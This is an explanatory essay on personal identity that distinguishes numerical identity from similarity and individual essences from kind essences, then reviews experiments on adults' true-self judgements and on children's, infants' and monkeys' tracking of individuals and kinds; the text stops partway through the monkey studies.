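# Evolved intuitions of an essential personal core, and whether they track metaphysical truth

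## What does it mean to say that a person has an essential core?

Philosophers of personal identity ask what a person is and what it takes for a person to go on existing through time. Psychologists study what people ordinarily believe about persons and where those beliefs come from. A view found in both fields combines the belief that a person is a single individual from infancy to death with the belief that something underneath the changes of body, memory and temperament stays the same and makes the person who they are. These beliefs need to be separated before anyone can ask whether evolution produced either of them, or whether either is true.

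### One woman and one photograph

Suppose a woman of eighty correctly points to a girl in an old class photograph and says, "That's me." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* presents a version of this case as a puzzle about what makes her that child and not one of the others. Her height, face, opinions and most of her memories have changed, and her eight-year-old granddaughter looks and behaves far more like the girl than the woman does. Yet the woman, not her granddaughter, is the same person as the girl.

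Numerical identity, the relation behind that count, is being one and the same thing. Qualitative similarity is the sharing of properties, and the granddaughter has more of it. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) gives three rules for numerical identity: everything is identical to itself (x = x); if x = y, then y = x; and if x = y and y = z, then x = z, a property called transitivity. So if two old women both claim to be the girl in the photograph, at most one of them is right, because if both were, they would be the same woman. Similarity isn't transitive, since a girl can resemble her mother, and the mother her own father, without the girl looking like her grandfather.

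To persist is to continue existing from one time to another, so the woman's remark about the photograph is a claim that she has persisted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, exact similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for persistence, though some changes may be drastic enough to end a person, and theories disagree about which. The evidence we use to recognize a person also differs from what makes that person persist. In the encyclopedia's example, you might pick out your friend Larry in a crowd by his Yankees jacket, but he doesn't stop existing when he takes it off.

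In everyday English, "same person" can express either relation. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues compare a friend who comes back from a life-changing semester abroad "not the same person" with a man who is not the same person as his identical twin. To test whether people keep the two senses apart, they had participants read about Phineas, a railroad worker who turns from kind to cruel, or from cruel to kind, after a head injury. Participants leaned further towards calling him a different person when he had become cruel. But when asked to count the people in the story, 92 to 93 per cent of the 268 in the analysis answered "one", whichever way he had changed. Urminsky and Bartels give a more familiar case. Someone whose grandmother has lost much of her mind may say "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and also "I visited my grandmother today", and feel no inconsistency.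 The remarks are consistent because the first is about what she was like and the second is about who she is.

### Essences of kinds and essences of individuals

Philosophers commonly divide a thing's properties into accidental ones, which it could have lacked, and essential ones, which it could not have lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* calls this the modal sense of "essential" and distinguishes it from an older sense, in which an essential property helps explain what the thing is. The two senses often, but not always, pick out the same properties. For example, Socrates could not have lacked the property of being such that 2 + 2 = 4, but that property does not help explain what he was.

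A property that a thing could not have lacked also differs from one that it cannot lose, so a feature that stays fixed for a person's whole life need not be part of what makes her who she is. Once Socrates had served as an Athenian soldier, he could never lose the property of having served, but he might easily never have served at all. Similarly, the woman will always have sat for that class photograph, but no one would call this her essence.

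An essence can belong to a kind or to an individual. Molouki and Bartels (2017) illustrate the difference with a skunk. One can ask whether an animal is still a skunk, or whether it is the same skunk as before. The woman shares whatever makes her human with her granddaughter and everyone else alive, so it cannot be what makes her this particular woman. For that she would need an individual essence, which *Essences of Individuals* (Marabello, 2024) defines as a property both necessary and sufficient for being that individual. She could not have existed without it, and nobody else, actual or possible, could have had it.

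One such property is being Sean Connery, which only Sean Connery could have. Philosophers call this kind of property a haecceity, or "thisness", and many of them dismiss it as trivial. Graeme Forbes makes a more substantial proposal, that Socrates's essence involves coming from the particular sperm and egg he came from. Neither property seems much like what people mean by who someone is deep down. A haecceity doesn't explain a person's kindness or temper, and her origin is a past event rather than something inside her now.

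One argument for individual essences, which Marabello takes from Penelope Mackie, starts by supposing that Connery and Cary Grant have none. They could then share all their essential properties (perhaps just being human) and differ only in accidental ones. Any life open to one would be open to the other. So there could be a world exactly like ours except that Connery lives Grant's whole life and Grant lives Connery's, and nothing about either man would make this the case. Anyone who thinks that facts about identity must rest on some feature of the things themselves therefore has a reason to believe each man has his own essence. Others accept that the two worlds could differ only in which man is which. Mackie herself thinks the search for non-trivial individual essences is "doomed to failure".

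### Essentialism as a claim about minds

That debate concerns how things are, whereas psychological essentialism is a claim about how people think. Medin and Ortony introduced it in *Psychological essentialism* (1989). As Ahn, Kalish and colleagues restate it, people act as if concepts had essential properties that determine what belongs to a category and also produce its surface features. Someone who thinks this way about tigers supposes that something inside a tiger makes it a tiger and gives it stripes, but may have no idea what that something is. Medin and Ortony use the word "placeholder" for this kind of belief, in which a person thinks a category has an essence without specifying what it is.

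The word "essentialism" has other meanings too, and Gelman, in *Psychological essentialism in children*, narrows it by asking where the essence is, what it does, and how much people know about it. The essence may be in the world or only in people's representations of the world. It may define the category, as being the mother of a parent defines a grandmother, or cause the category's typical features, as tiger DNA might. People may know what the essence is or only assume that there is one. Psychologists in this tradition study essences that people represent and take to be causes, but mostly cannot specify.

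Essentialist beliefs can be strong, common and wrong. Biological species evolve, and their members share no inner property that makes each of them a member. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) cites a survey in which most Americans agreed that two people of the same race are always more genetically alike than two people of different races, which is false. Gelman calls essentialism a cognitive bias because of such errors. But these errors are about categories, and someone who is wrong about species and race could still be right that an individual person has an essential core.

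Evidence about categories does not automatically apply to beliefs about individual persons. Gelman treats the essentialism of personal identity as related to psychological essentialism but different from it. The essentialism of personal identity includes the belief in a true self, the part of a person that people regard as who that person really is deep down. Whether the same habit of mind produces both kinds of essentialism is an empirical question, but they seem similar in structure. For example, a man may be sure that his real grandmother is still in there somewhere, and that this real grandmother explains how she used to treat people, without being able to say what the real grandmother is.

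### Continuity and a core

To believe that a person has an essential core is to believe that a hidden, unchanging element makes them who they are. This differs from the belief in continuity, which holds that a person at one time is numerically identical to a person at another. The woman with the photograph may well hold both beliefs, but either could be true without the other.

A person might persist without an essential core. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a student who pays a fine for overdue library books. Years later, as a lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. If overlapping links of this sort are enough for persistence, the old woman is the student, even though no single memory lasts from her youth to her old age. On this view, her values, her tastes and the matter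 in her body could also be replaced gradually until nothing original remained, and she would still have existed throughout.

On John Locke's view of persons, an essential core could last even when the person does not. Shoemaker and Tobia explain in *Personal Identity* that, for Locke, being the same person depends on consciousness of past experiences, not on being the same soul or the same human animal. Suppose one soul belonged first to a soldier and later to a nurse with no memory of the soldier's life, and gave each of them their deepest character. The soul would be a hidden core that lasted unchanged through both lives and made each of them the sort of person they were, yet on Locke's view they would be two people. If the soul instead passed through a series of people who each lived for a single day, with no memory of earlier lives, the core would last throughout but no person would continue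 from one day to the next.

That example works only because two people can share the core. If a core is instead an individual essence, which by definition nobody else could have, then whoever has the same core at two times is the same person, and the belief in a core implies continuity. When people talk about "who she really is", they usually don't specify whether they mean a deep character, which an exact duplicate could also have, or something that only she could have.

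### What might make the woman and the girl one person?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's continued existence consists in anything more basic. Reductionists say it consists only in physical and psychological relations. Derek Parfit (1973) compared persons with nations, arguing that once we know how a nation's continuities weakened, there is no separate fact left to discover about whether the nation ceased to exist.

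Non-reductionists hold that a person's persistence is a further fact. The most familiar version says that each of us is, or has, an immaterial soul, and that the woman is the same person as the girl because the soul is the same. Shoemaker and Tobia point out that a philosopher can reject souls and still believe in a further fact.

Psychological reductionists say that the woman is the girl because her present mental life descends from the girl's through a chain of causes, with each stage inheriting beliefs, memories, intentions and traits from the one before. Most add that only one future person at a time can inherit in this way, since otherwise one person could be two people. Most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have supported some version of this view.

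Bodily reductionists say that a person's persistence depends on physical facts, such as having the same body, and not on psychology. On their view, the woman is the girl because the girl's body grew into hers, and she would be even if she remembered nothing and her character had changed entirely.

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism. If that is what we are, then each of us persists exactly as long as the organism does. On this view, each of us was once an embryo and could survive in a permanent vegetative state.

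According to the no-self view, there is no separate subject who has a person's experiences. In the milder form of this view, a person is a series of mental states and events linked by causal relations. Parfit (1987) calls this the Bundle Theory in *Divided minds and the nature of persons* and connects it with Buddhist thought. In the stronger form, persons do not exist at all.

Conventionalists think that what a person can survive depends at least partly on people's attitudes and practices. Longenecker (2021), in *Community-Made Selves*, imagines a machine that records everything about a traveller, takes them apart and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. If one community fears the machine as death and another treats it as fast travel, conventionalism implies that members of the first community die in it and members of the second survive.

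Only the version of non-reductionism that posits souls includes a hidden, lasting element. On most of the other views, the woman can be right about the photograph without having a core.

Suppose, then, that evolution explains why she believes that something in her now was already in her as a girl. Perhaps the explanation is only that this belief helped her ancestors, and it doesn't assume that a core exists. A debunking argument uses such an explanation as a reason to give up the belief. But evolution also shaped eyesight, and people who see a tiger are generally right that one is there. If evolution explains why we believe in a core, what follows about whether one exists?

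## Do adults believe in an unchanging core?

Whether an evolutionary explanation should make us give up belief in a core matters only if we have that belief. According to Collier (2021), in *Natural belief in persistent selves*, David Hume held that we ordinarily take ourselves to be the same person through life, and also suppose that some part of us never changes. Hume based this only on "daily experience and observation". Psychologists have since collected data, usually by describing someone who changes and asking participants what has become of that person. Their results are fairly consistent, but it is harder to establish which sense of "same person" participants have in mind.

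### Changes for the better

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked 130 people questions about why a person had changed. Some read about a neglectful father who became caring, and others about a caring father who became neglectful. They could attribute the change to the man's true self, defined as "the deepest, most essential aspect of his being", to his surface self, meaning what he had learned from society or other people, or to neither. Participants chose the true self more often when the change was for the better. People who answer this way seem to think that the father who improved became who he had been all along, and that the father who got worse moved away from who he really was.

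*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) reports a repeat of the study with 803 Americans. Each participant judged four moral improvements, four moral declines and four neutral changes, such as coming to prefer a different kind of computer. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the improvements, 2.14 of the declines and 1.46 of the neutral changes to the true self. The type of change accounted for about 20 per cent of the relevant variation in answers, down from 39 per cent in the original study. Lee and Feldman had expected a drop because they thought the original estimate was probably too high.

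The neglectful father is one of the weaker cases. In Lee and Feldman's version, which doesn't give the parent's sex, 72 per cent attributed the change to the true self when the parent improved and 63 per cent when the parent got worse. For a change involving alcoholism, the figures were 65 and 35 per cent. For a boss the pattern reversed, with 44 per cent for improvement and 59 per cent for decline, although on a separate nine-point rating participants still saw the improved boss as slightly truer to his or her deepest self.

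Participants also attributed more than half of the declines to the true self. So people tend to see the true self as good, but they are far from convinced that it can't be bad. Lee and Feldman also asked participants directly how morally good and how morally bad the average person's true self is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean ratings were 71.8 for good and 27.2 for bad. Participants rated their own true selves more favorably, with means of 82.8 for good and 15.0 for bad.

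Almost everyone chose one of the two selves. Of the 408 people who read about the neglectful parent improving, only 5 picked neither. This may be because the idea of a true self comes naturally to people, but the researchers had also just defined it for them.

People disagree about what counts as an improvement. In a second study, with 201 people, Newman and colleagues used changes that liberals and conservatives value differently, such as an atheist becoming religious, or someone who denied global warming coming to support the environment. Newman and colleagues found a small effect of politics, and Lee and Feldman found a large one. On a nine-point scale, liberals saw the true self more in the liberal changes (6.11 against 4.89), and conservatives saw it more in the conservative ones (6.63 against 5.57). So two people can agree on the facts of a man's religious conversion but disagree about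 whether it revealed his true self.

### Which losses change a person most?

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) compared moral traits with memories, desires and other parts of the mind. In the first of five studies, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. In one version he thinks and acts as he did before. In each of the others he has lost his ability to recognize objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants then rated the statement "The transplant recipient is still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

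The mean was 2.3 when nothing about his mind had changed and 2.7 when he couldn't recognize objects. It was 3.7 when he lost his memories, and also when he lost his desires. The mean passed the neutral point of 4 only when he lost his conscience, reaching 4.8.

In another study, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove one trait, and rated how much the person would change. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how far each change in him had altered his true self. Both scales ran from 0 to 100 per cent.

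| Type of trait | Change in a person who takes the pill | Change in the friend's true self |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

Moral traits also came first when 318 people said what would travel with a soul into a new body, and when 118 people chose which traits would survive reincarnation. Participants who didn't believe in souls or reincarnation answered much like those who did. Lee and Feldman report that Wong and Feldman have since replicated Strohminger and Nichols's work.

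Scores for different kinds of memory varied widely. Participants thought that losing cherished memories of time with one's parents would change a person by 53.4 per cent, and losing memories of commuting to work by 21.7 per cent. Losing the ability to recognize loved ones scored 69.0, and losing the ability to recognize celebrities 18.9. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity mainly through their connection with other people.

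Strohminger and Nichols say that they are studying beliefs about numerical identity, but it is hard to see how someone who answers "60 per cent" could be making a judgement about that, since the man who took the pill either is or isn't the man who existed before. In a footnote they acknowledge that some philosophers regard identity as all-or-nothing, and reply that people judge partial survival to be possible. Perhaps people do, but we would also expect a percentage from someone who is judging how much a person has changed.

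The traits at the top of the scale don't look like individual essences either. Nearly everyone has some empathy and a conscience, so these can't distinguish Jim from his neighbours. Fingerprints do distinguish him, but participants thought they were the least likely of all the traits to travel with a soul.

One result in the pill study also fits poorly with the idea that improvements leave a person the same. Participants judged that a pill removing psychopathy would change a person most, at 73.6 per cent, compared with 64.3 per cent for a pill removing empathy.

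Moral traits might matter for a more general reason. Chen (2017), in *Causal Structure of Personal Identity*, proposes that people treat a feature as defining someone when they think it is causally linked to many of that person's other features. If so, no single type of trait is always the most important. A memory could define one person as much as honesty defines another, if people thought enough of the first person's other traits depended on it.

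Strohminger and Nichols later studied the families of people with neurodegenerative diseases, in work published in 2015. Frontotemporal dementia affects moral judgement, while Alzheimer's disease affects memory, language and other cognitive functions. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* reports that the families of patients with frontotemporal dementia felt more acutely that they had lost the person's true self. According to *Putting your money where your self is*, changes in patients' morality strongly determined how much their identity seemed to have changed. So the importance of morality doesn't depend on stories about pills and transplants. But a wife who says that her husband's true self has gone may still think he is the man she married.

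### Where the idea of a true self comes from

People could care about moral character without believing in a core. In *Why Do People Believe in a "True Self"?*, Christy, Schlegel and Cimpian (2019) tested whether belief in a true self comes from the same essentialist thinking that people apply to categories. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Christy asks whether we think Aunt Jo has an "Aunt Jo-ness" for the same reason that we think cats share a cat-ness.

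In the first four of their eight studies, participants described the true self much as people describe essences, as immutable, part of the person's nature, and informative about the person. The fifth study found that people who believed more strongly in true selves also tended to hold other essentialist beliefs, such as that girls are a fundamentally distinct kind of person. This correlation could have a less interesting explanation, such as some people agreeing with sweeping statements of any sort.

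The last three studies are better evidence, because Christy and colleagues assigned people at random to read different articles, which they had written themselves and presented as real journalism. One article said that every culture throughout history had recognized men and women as fundamentally distinct. Another said that ideas of gender had varied a great deal. People who read the first article then agreed more strongly that their own identity was organized around an essential core, though neither article had discussed individual selves. This suggests that essentialist thinking is one cause of the belief in a true self, and Christy and colleagues claim only that it explains the belief in part. Readers may also have carried over a way of talking from the article to the questionnaire. (Why the true self should seem *good* is a further question, since an essence could just as well be bad.)

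The word "immutable" is the closest any of these studies comes to Hume's claim, but it conflicts with the answers about the old friend. Strohminger and Nichols's participants said that becoming racist would alter his true self by 74 per cent, and becoming cruel by 71 per cent. If the true self never changes, both answers should have been zero. Their scale encouraged answers above zero, so this doesn't refute Christy and colleagues, but it suggests that people can describe the same true self as fixed or as changing, depending on the question.

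### Does becoming cruel end a person?

The story of Phineas, the railroad worker whose character changes after a head injury, comes from a 2015 study by Kevin Tobia. Tobia wanted participants to think about numerical identity, so he added two characters who disagree. Art thinks one person has gone through changes, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and the man after the accident is someone else. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart).

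Participants agreed with Bart more when Phineas turned cruel than when he turned kind, with averages of roughly 3.3 and 2.6 according to Schwenkler and colleagues. This difference got most of the attention afterwards, but both averages are below 4. So even when Phineas became cruel, participants leaned on the whole towards Art, who thinks that Phineas is still there.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (a co-author of the 2014 paper on the true self) objected in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many experiments of this kind fail to separate similarity from identity, and so don't support their conclusions about identity. They argued that people who call Phineas a different person mean that he is now very unlike his old self.

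In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) replied that similarity can't explain the results. Suppose Bob starts out kind and becomes a man who robs stores and kicks dogs, or starts out as that man and becomes kind. The change is equally large in both cases, so people judging only similarity should treat them alike. But people more readily say that Bob is still the same person when he has improved. De Freitas and colleagues add that participants' belief in a morally good essence, rather than their ratings of similarity, explains their judgements of identity.

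De Freitas and colleagues also think we should take people more literally. When Phineas Gage's family said he was "no longer Gage", they presumably felt that the man they loved had gone, and relatives of people with severe dementia may feel that only a shell is left. (The Gage anecdote is weak evidence, since Shoemaker and Tobia say it is unclear whether this account of him is history or myth.) Passports, birthdays and taxes stay the same when someone turns cruel, but De Freitas and colleagues say these go with a person's legal identity, which the body is enough to preserve. They reach this conclusion about what people believe: "Eliminate this quality, and you eliminate the person."

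In their answer, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept that people see a good true self in others. They also accept their opponents' explanation of the difference between the two stories about Bob, which is that his improvement seems like less of a transformation if people think the kind Bob was already there. But people can think kindness is the most important thing about Bob without thinking he would cease to exist if he lost it. Starmans and Bloom compare "no longer Gage" with "I'm just not myself today", which nobody means literally.

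Starmans and Bloom also imagine that Bob dies and surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body. We would give the patient a new name and a new legal identity, although the body is still Bob's. We don't do this when someone becomes immoral, which Starmans and Bloom explain by saying that nobody thinks a new person has arrived.

The argument from the two Bobs shows that people aren't simply adding up similarities. But it leaves open a third possibility, that people are judging whether Bob still has the traits they think of as really his. Joshua Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, illustrates the puzzle with a bank account. If the man after the accident tried to withdraw Phineas's money, nobody would find it plausible to tell him, "You can't withdraw money from Phineas's account – you aren't Phineas." So everyone takes him to be Phineas in one sense, and anyone who denies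 that he is Phineas must be using another.

In Schwenkler and colleagues' experiment, the same participants answered both kinds of question. The experiment reproduced Tobia's result, yet nearly all the participants counted only one person in the story. De Freitas and colleagues could reply that participants were counting bodies. But participants also agreed strongly that the man after the accident "was originally" kind and had then become cruel, or the reverse. It would be odd to say this of a man you believed came into existence when Phineas ceased to exist.

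### What people think would end a person

Finlay and Starmans ran four studies with 2,446 participants in all. They first used simple examples about objects to illustrate the two meanings of "same", then asked which meaning applied to various changes in a person. The earlier findings about moral change turned out to reflect judgments of similarity. But most participants said that replacing someone's entire brain, or soul, with another person's made him a numerically different person.

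In one of their stories, a man named Tom receives brain tissue from a dead donor. According to De Freitas and Rips, most participants thought that Tom's identity had changed when all of his brain tissue came from the donor, but not when 75 per cent of it did. This is strong evidence that ordinary people have a concept of numerical identity and can apply it when the question is clear. It also counts against the suggestion that people merely count bodies, since Tom's body is the same in both versions. A substantial minority disagreed even when the whole brain had been replaced, so people may disagree about what a person's continued existence depends on.

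Answers can also change with the wording of a case. *The moral self and moral duties* describes an experiment by Nichols and Bruno (2010) in which surgeons transplant Jim's brain into another body. People said that the patient was still Jim if his memories had survived, but not if they had been erased. This seems to support the view that memory is necessary to remain the same person.

The philosopher Bernard Williams had already described a case that suggests the opposite. Suppose a surgeon tells you that he will wipe your memories and then cause you great pain. You would probably still dread the pain. When Nichols and Bruno asked people about a man who would lose his distinctive mental states before a painful procedure, most said he would feel the pain.

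So people tend to deny that a man without his memories is still Jim, yet they tend to think that a man who loses his memories will still be there to feel pain afterwards. Starmans and Bloom's distinction may explain this, because people could be judging what he is like when asked if he is "still Jim", but who will be suffering when asked about pain. The pain question is also flawed, though, because a researcher who asks whether *he* will feel it has already spoken of the patient as one person before and after the operation.

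Schwenkler and colleagues noticed a similar fault in Strohminger and Nichols's transplant story. Saying that the recipient "has lost his memories" implies that he once had them, and so existed before the surgery. For a second experiment, with 183 people, they changed the wording to "has no memories". In their view, the two experiments together support the criticism that earlier researchers had failed to separate numerical identity from similarity.

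Copying a person raises another difficulty, since one person can't be identical to two. Weaver and Turri (2018) told people about Derek, whom a machine copies and sends to two planets at once. One copy hugs his wife on Venus while the other hugs his mother on Mars. Seventy per cent of participants said Derek hugged both women. If they meant this literally, ordinary people don't think of a person as a single individual in the way numerical identity requires.

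De Freitas and Rips suspected that they didn't mean it literally. In five experiments of their own, most participants settled on one individual when they had any reason to favour one over the other. When the original person split into two identical copies, fewer people said that both were the original once they understood what this implied in practice, such as both copies sharing a bedroom with the original's spouse. Participants who imagined splitting in two themselves reported that they couldn't imagine having both perspectives at once. De Freitas and Rips conclude that people think of themselves and others as strictly single individuals.

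### How far does the belief in a core go?

The evidence for the belief in continuity is therefore good. People keep track of one individual through a complete reversal of character, and most do so through the replacement of three-quarters of a brain. The belief also appears when people talk about their own lives. Troll and Skaff interviewed people aged 85 and over, and found that most of them felt they were still the same person, though they acknowledged that they had changed. (Most of the other participants in these studies were Americans answering questions online, so how far the results hold elsewhere is a separate matter.)

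Those interviews are weaker evidence for an unchanging core. An old man who says he is the same person he always was may mean that something inside him has never changed, or only that he is the one who lived all those years.

Participants in the political study rated how far they agreed that, at a person's very essence, "there was always something deep within them" calling them to the new way of life, and that this true self had then emerged. In Lee and Feldman's sample, the average was 5.88 for the liberal changes and 5.51 for the conservative ones, on a nine-point scale with a midpoint of 5. That is only mild agreement, and the average fell slightly below the midpoint when liberals judged changes in a conservative direction. People who were certain that everyone has an unchanging core could still answer this way if they doubted that the particular change came from it. But these averages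 are not evidence that people see a hidden constant behind every large change in someone's life.

Some participants bring up the idea without being given a definition of the true self. When Strohminger and Nichols asked people to explain their ratings of Jim, 61 per cent of those who had read about him losing his conscience wrote that morality is what gives a person his identity. One called conscience "a huge component of what makes up our identity and our soul". However, only about thirty people read that version, and the story had just drawn their attention to conscience.

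Most adults in these samples will describe a deep part of a person that is mostly good and fairly stable, and many will call it unchanging when asked. It is much less clear whether they think this part makes someone numerically the same person. If they did, they should have judged that Jim no longer existed once he lost his conscience, but the better-designed experiments suggest that people don't think losing one's goodness ends a person. Finlay and Starmans's finding about souls is the closest evidence for such a belief, since a soul is both hidden and supposed to last. But the researchers put the soul in the story themselves, and most participants gave the same answer when the brain was replaced.

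## How early does it appear, and do other animals show it?

If evolution helped produce the adult belief in a deep, lasting part of a person, we might expect signs of it in young children, and perhaps in other primates. Some philosophers expected neither, including Jerry Fodor, who called psychological essentialism a "late and sophisticated achievement" (quoted in Rakoczy and Cacchione's *Essentialism*). Fodor thought it grew out of modern science, which explains visible things by hidden ones such as genes. Gelman points out that preschool children are a good test of this idea because they know almost nothing about genes.

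If preschoolers are essentialists, Fodor is wrong, but it doesn't follow that their essentialism evolved, because a five-year-old has had five years to learn it. Gelman describes a study in which Peretz-Lange and Kaebnick asked children aged 4 to 8 whether someone switched at birth would take after the birth parents or the adoptive parents. Traditionally conceived children were three times as likely to choose the birth parents, the essentialist answer, as children who had been adopted or conceived with a donor. So family circumstances seem to make a difference even at this age. Late appearance wouldn't rule out an evolved origin either, since some evolved traits, such as beards, don't appear until puberty.

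Evidence from other primates has similar limits. When humans and apes share an ability, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor, which would make it older than language. But two species can also evolve an ability separately, and an ape may pass a test by different means from a child. Even clear evidence that both species inherited the ability wouldn't show whether it was an adaptation or a by-product.

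What a test measures also matters. A child might pass because she can follow one individual through a change, because she thinks something hidden inside matters, or because she cares about an object's history. Believing in a personal core requires more than any one of these.

### Can a raccoon become a skunk?

In the best-known test, Frank Keil (1989) told children about a raccoon that people shave, paint or operate on until it looks, and even smells, like a skunk, then asked them what the animal was. Rakoczy and Cacchione report that children from the age of 4 or 5 firmly say it is still a raccoon. Gelman gives a later age in a recent review, reporting that children of 4 or 5 deny that a porcupine can become a cactus but are not as clear about raccoons and skunks until 7 or 8. Perhaps the younger children find it easier to rule out a change when the two things are very different.

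Children have similar views about upbringing and insides. When told that a newborn kangaroo goes to live with goats, preschoolers typically say the kangaroo will grow up to have a pouch and be good at hopping. By 4 or 5, they also tend to say that a dog without its insides would no longer be a dog and couldn't bark. One child told the researchers that "every dog has the same stuff" inside.

This is good evidence that children believe hidden insides make an animal the kind of animal it is. It is much weaker evidence about what they think makes an animal the same individual, because Keil asked *what* the animal was, not *which* animal it was, and the story treated it as one animal throughout.

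Studies using transplant stories come closer to showing a belief about individuals. *Young Children's Inductive Inferences Within Animals Are Affected by Whether Animals Are Presented Anthropomorphically in Films* summarizes research in which many 4- and 5-year-olds expected someone with a new heart to behave like the donor, whether the donor was a person or a pig. But in one study that Gelman cites, 6- and 7-year-olds thought a child with a pig's heart would be only slightly more likely to enjoy rolling in mud. These children believe that something inside a creature affects its character, but they don't necessarily think it makes the creature who it is, since the child with the pig's heart is apparently still the same child.

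Corriveau, Pasquini and Harris (2005) describe an experiment in which a cow's brain went into the body of a horse that had none. Children aged 5 to 9 and adults said what the resulting animal would think and remember, where it would prefer to live, and what it would look and sound like. The view that thoughts and memories go with the brain emerged between the ages of 5 and 8, so children seem to need several years to reach it. The same view lies behind most adults' judgement that a new brain makes a new person. But the more general idea that a mind can survive a change of body doesn't depend on knowing about brains, since Corriveau and colleagues note that it was already common in folk tales in Homer's time.

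### Copying a blanket and copying a hamster

A duplicate lets researchers separate an individual from all its visible properties. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom, in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), showed young children a machine that seemed to copy any object placed in it. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a replica.

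In the first study, some children brought an attachment object that they took to bed every night, and others brought a favourite toy. The children with attachment objects were less willing to accept a copy. A quarter of them refused to let the machine copy the object at all, and most of the rest wanted the original back. This might mean they valued the original for itself, but they may also have suspected the copy would smell or feel wrong.

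The second study helps with that problem because the children had never encountered the objects before. They often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they showed no such preference when the object was valuable for another reason, such as being made of silver. Hood and Bloom conclude that children's attachment to individual objects does not depend on any properties they can perceive.

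These children were tracking an individual object, since wanting the original back means thinking of the copy as a separate one. They also cared about the original's history. Neither requires believing that the original has something hidden inside it that the copy lacks. A child can prefer the Queen's goblet because the Queen owned it, just as an adult can prefer an original painting because of who painted it.

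Hood later used the same kind of trick with a live animal. Young children aren't good at answering thought experiments, Hood explains in HuffPost, so the researchers borrowed an idea from *The Prestige*, a story about rival magicians. They showed children two empty metal boxes covered in dials, lights and switches. They put a hamster in one, and the machine then appeared to produce an identical hamster.

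In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) report five studies of this kind with 5- and 6-year-olds. In the first, children thought that the duplicate shared more of the original's physical properties than of its episodic memories (memories of particular events). According to Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early*, about half of the children denied that the two hamsters had the same memories.

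Children might have answered this way because they thought the machine could copy objects but not records of the past. The second study tested this with a digital camera. Children were more willing to say the machine had copied the camera's record of events than the hamster's memories, so they treated the hamster's memories as different from other records. Hood and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations in two further studies.

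The last study is the most relevant to individuals. When the original hamster had a name, the share of children who denied that the duplicate shared its memories rose to about 70 per cent. A name encourages people to think of a hamster as one particular animal, without changing what the hamster is like. This suggests that children connect being a particular individual with having a mental life that a physical copy wouldn't share.

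This result still doesn't show that children believe in a core. A memory of being tickled this morning isn't a lifelong, unchanging part of a hamster, and children may simply have thought that only the hamster who was tickled could remember it. About half the children in the unnamed case didn't even deny that the hamsters shared the memories.

### How many things are in the box?

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers watch where they look and how long they search. The method goes back to *Infants' metaphysics* (Xu and Carey, 1996). In a typical version, an infant sees a toy duck go into a box and a ball come out. An infant who thinks a duck can't turn into a ball should expect the duck to still be inside and keep searching for it.

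Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, tested how infants work out that a box holds two objects by letting them reach inside. Twelve-month-olds and a younger group both searched for a second object when the objects' positions had shown that there were two, for example when both had been visible at once. When the only clue was that the objects differed in kind or appearance, only the 12-month-olds kept reaching.

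Researchers call the ability to use such clues about kinds *sortal object individuation*. A sortal concept, such as "duck", gives you a way to count things and to decide whether one you see now is the same one you saw before. "Red thing" may not give you a way to count, because it is unclear whether a red duck's wing counts separately from the duck.

Ducks and balls also look different, so an infant could succeed by noticing appearances. Xu, Carey and Quint (2004) found that 12-month-olds relied on differences in shape, which usually go with differences in kind, and tended to fail when the objects differed only in ways that two members of one kind often do. This supports the claim that they were thinking about kinds. But it also means that the ability infants use to tell a duck from a ball may not let them tell one duck from another, and recognizing a particular person among other people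 requires more than telling kinds apart.

Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) separated appearance from identity with a soft toy that looked like a bunny until someone turned it inside out, when it looked like a carrot. They showed half of a group of 14-month-olds how such toys worked. Then the infants saw a bunny go into a box and found a carrot there. Those who hadn't been shown how the toys worked kept searching, apparently for the bunny. Those who had been shown searched no longer than when a bunny went in and a bunny came out.

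The infants tracked an individual toy even though it seemed to change from one kind of thing to another, which is impressive. It is less clear that they believed in an essence, because they had seen that one toy could have two appearances and used that knowledge. In Keil's story, by contrast, nobody tells the child what makes a painted raccoon still a raccoon.

Many 8-month-olds seem to assume that objects which move by themselves and show other signs of life are not hollow. In a 2008 study by Newman, Herrmann and others, 14-month-olds trying to work out why a toy cat moved by itself paid more attention to what was inside it than to what was outside. So infants may think by the age of one that insides cause behaviour, although this doesn't show that they think the insides also make the cat the particular cat it is.

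### A banana that looks like a carrot

Phillips and Santos (2007), in *Evidence for kind representations in the absence of language*, gave a similar problem to rhesus monkeys. The experimenter pretended to cut a piece from a coconut or an apple and put it in a box, but the piece was white plastic that could have come from either fruit. Monkeys who saw the coconut being "cut" searched longer if they then found apple, so they weren't just matching what they found to what they had seen go in.

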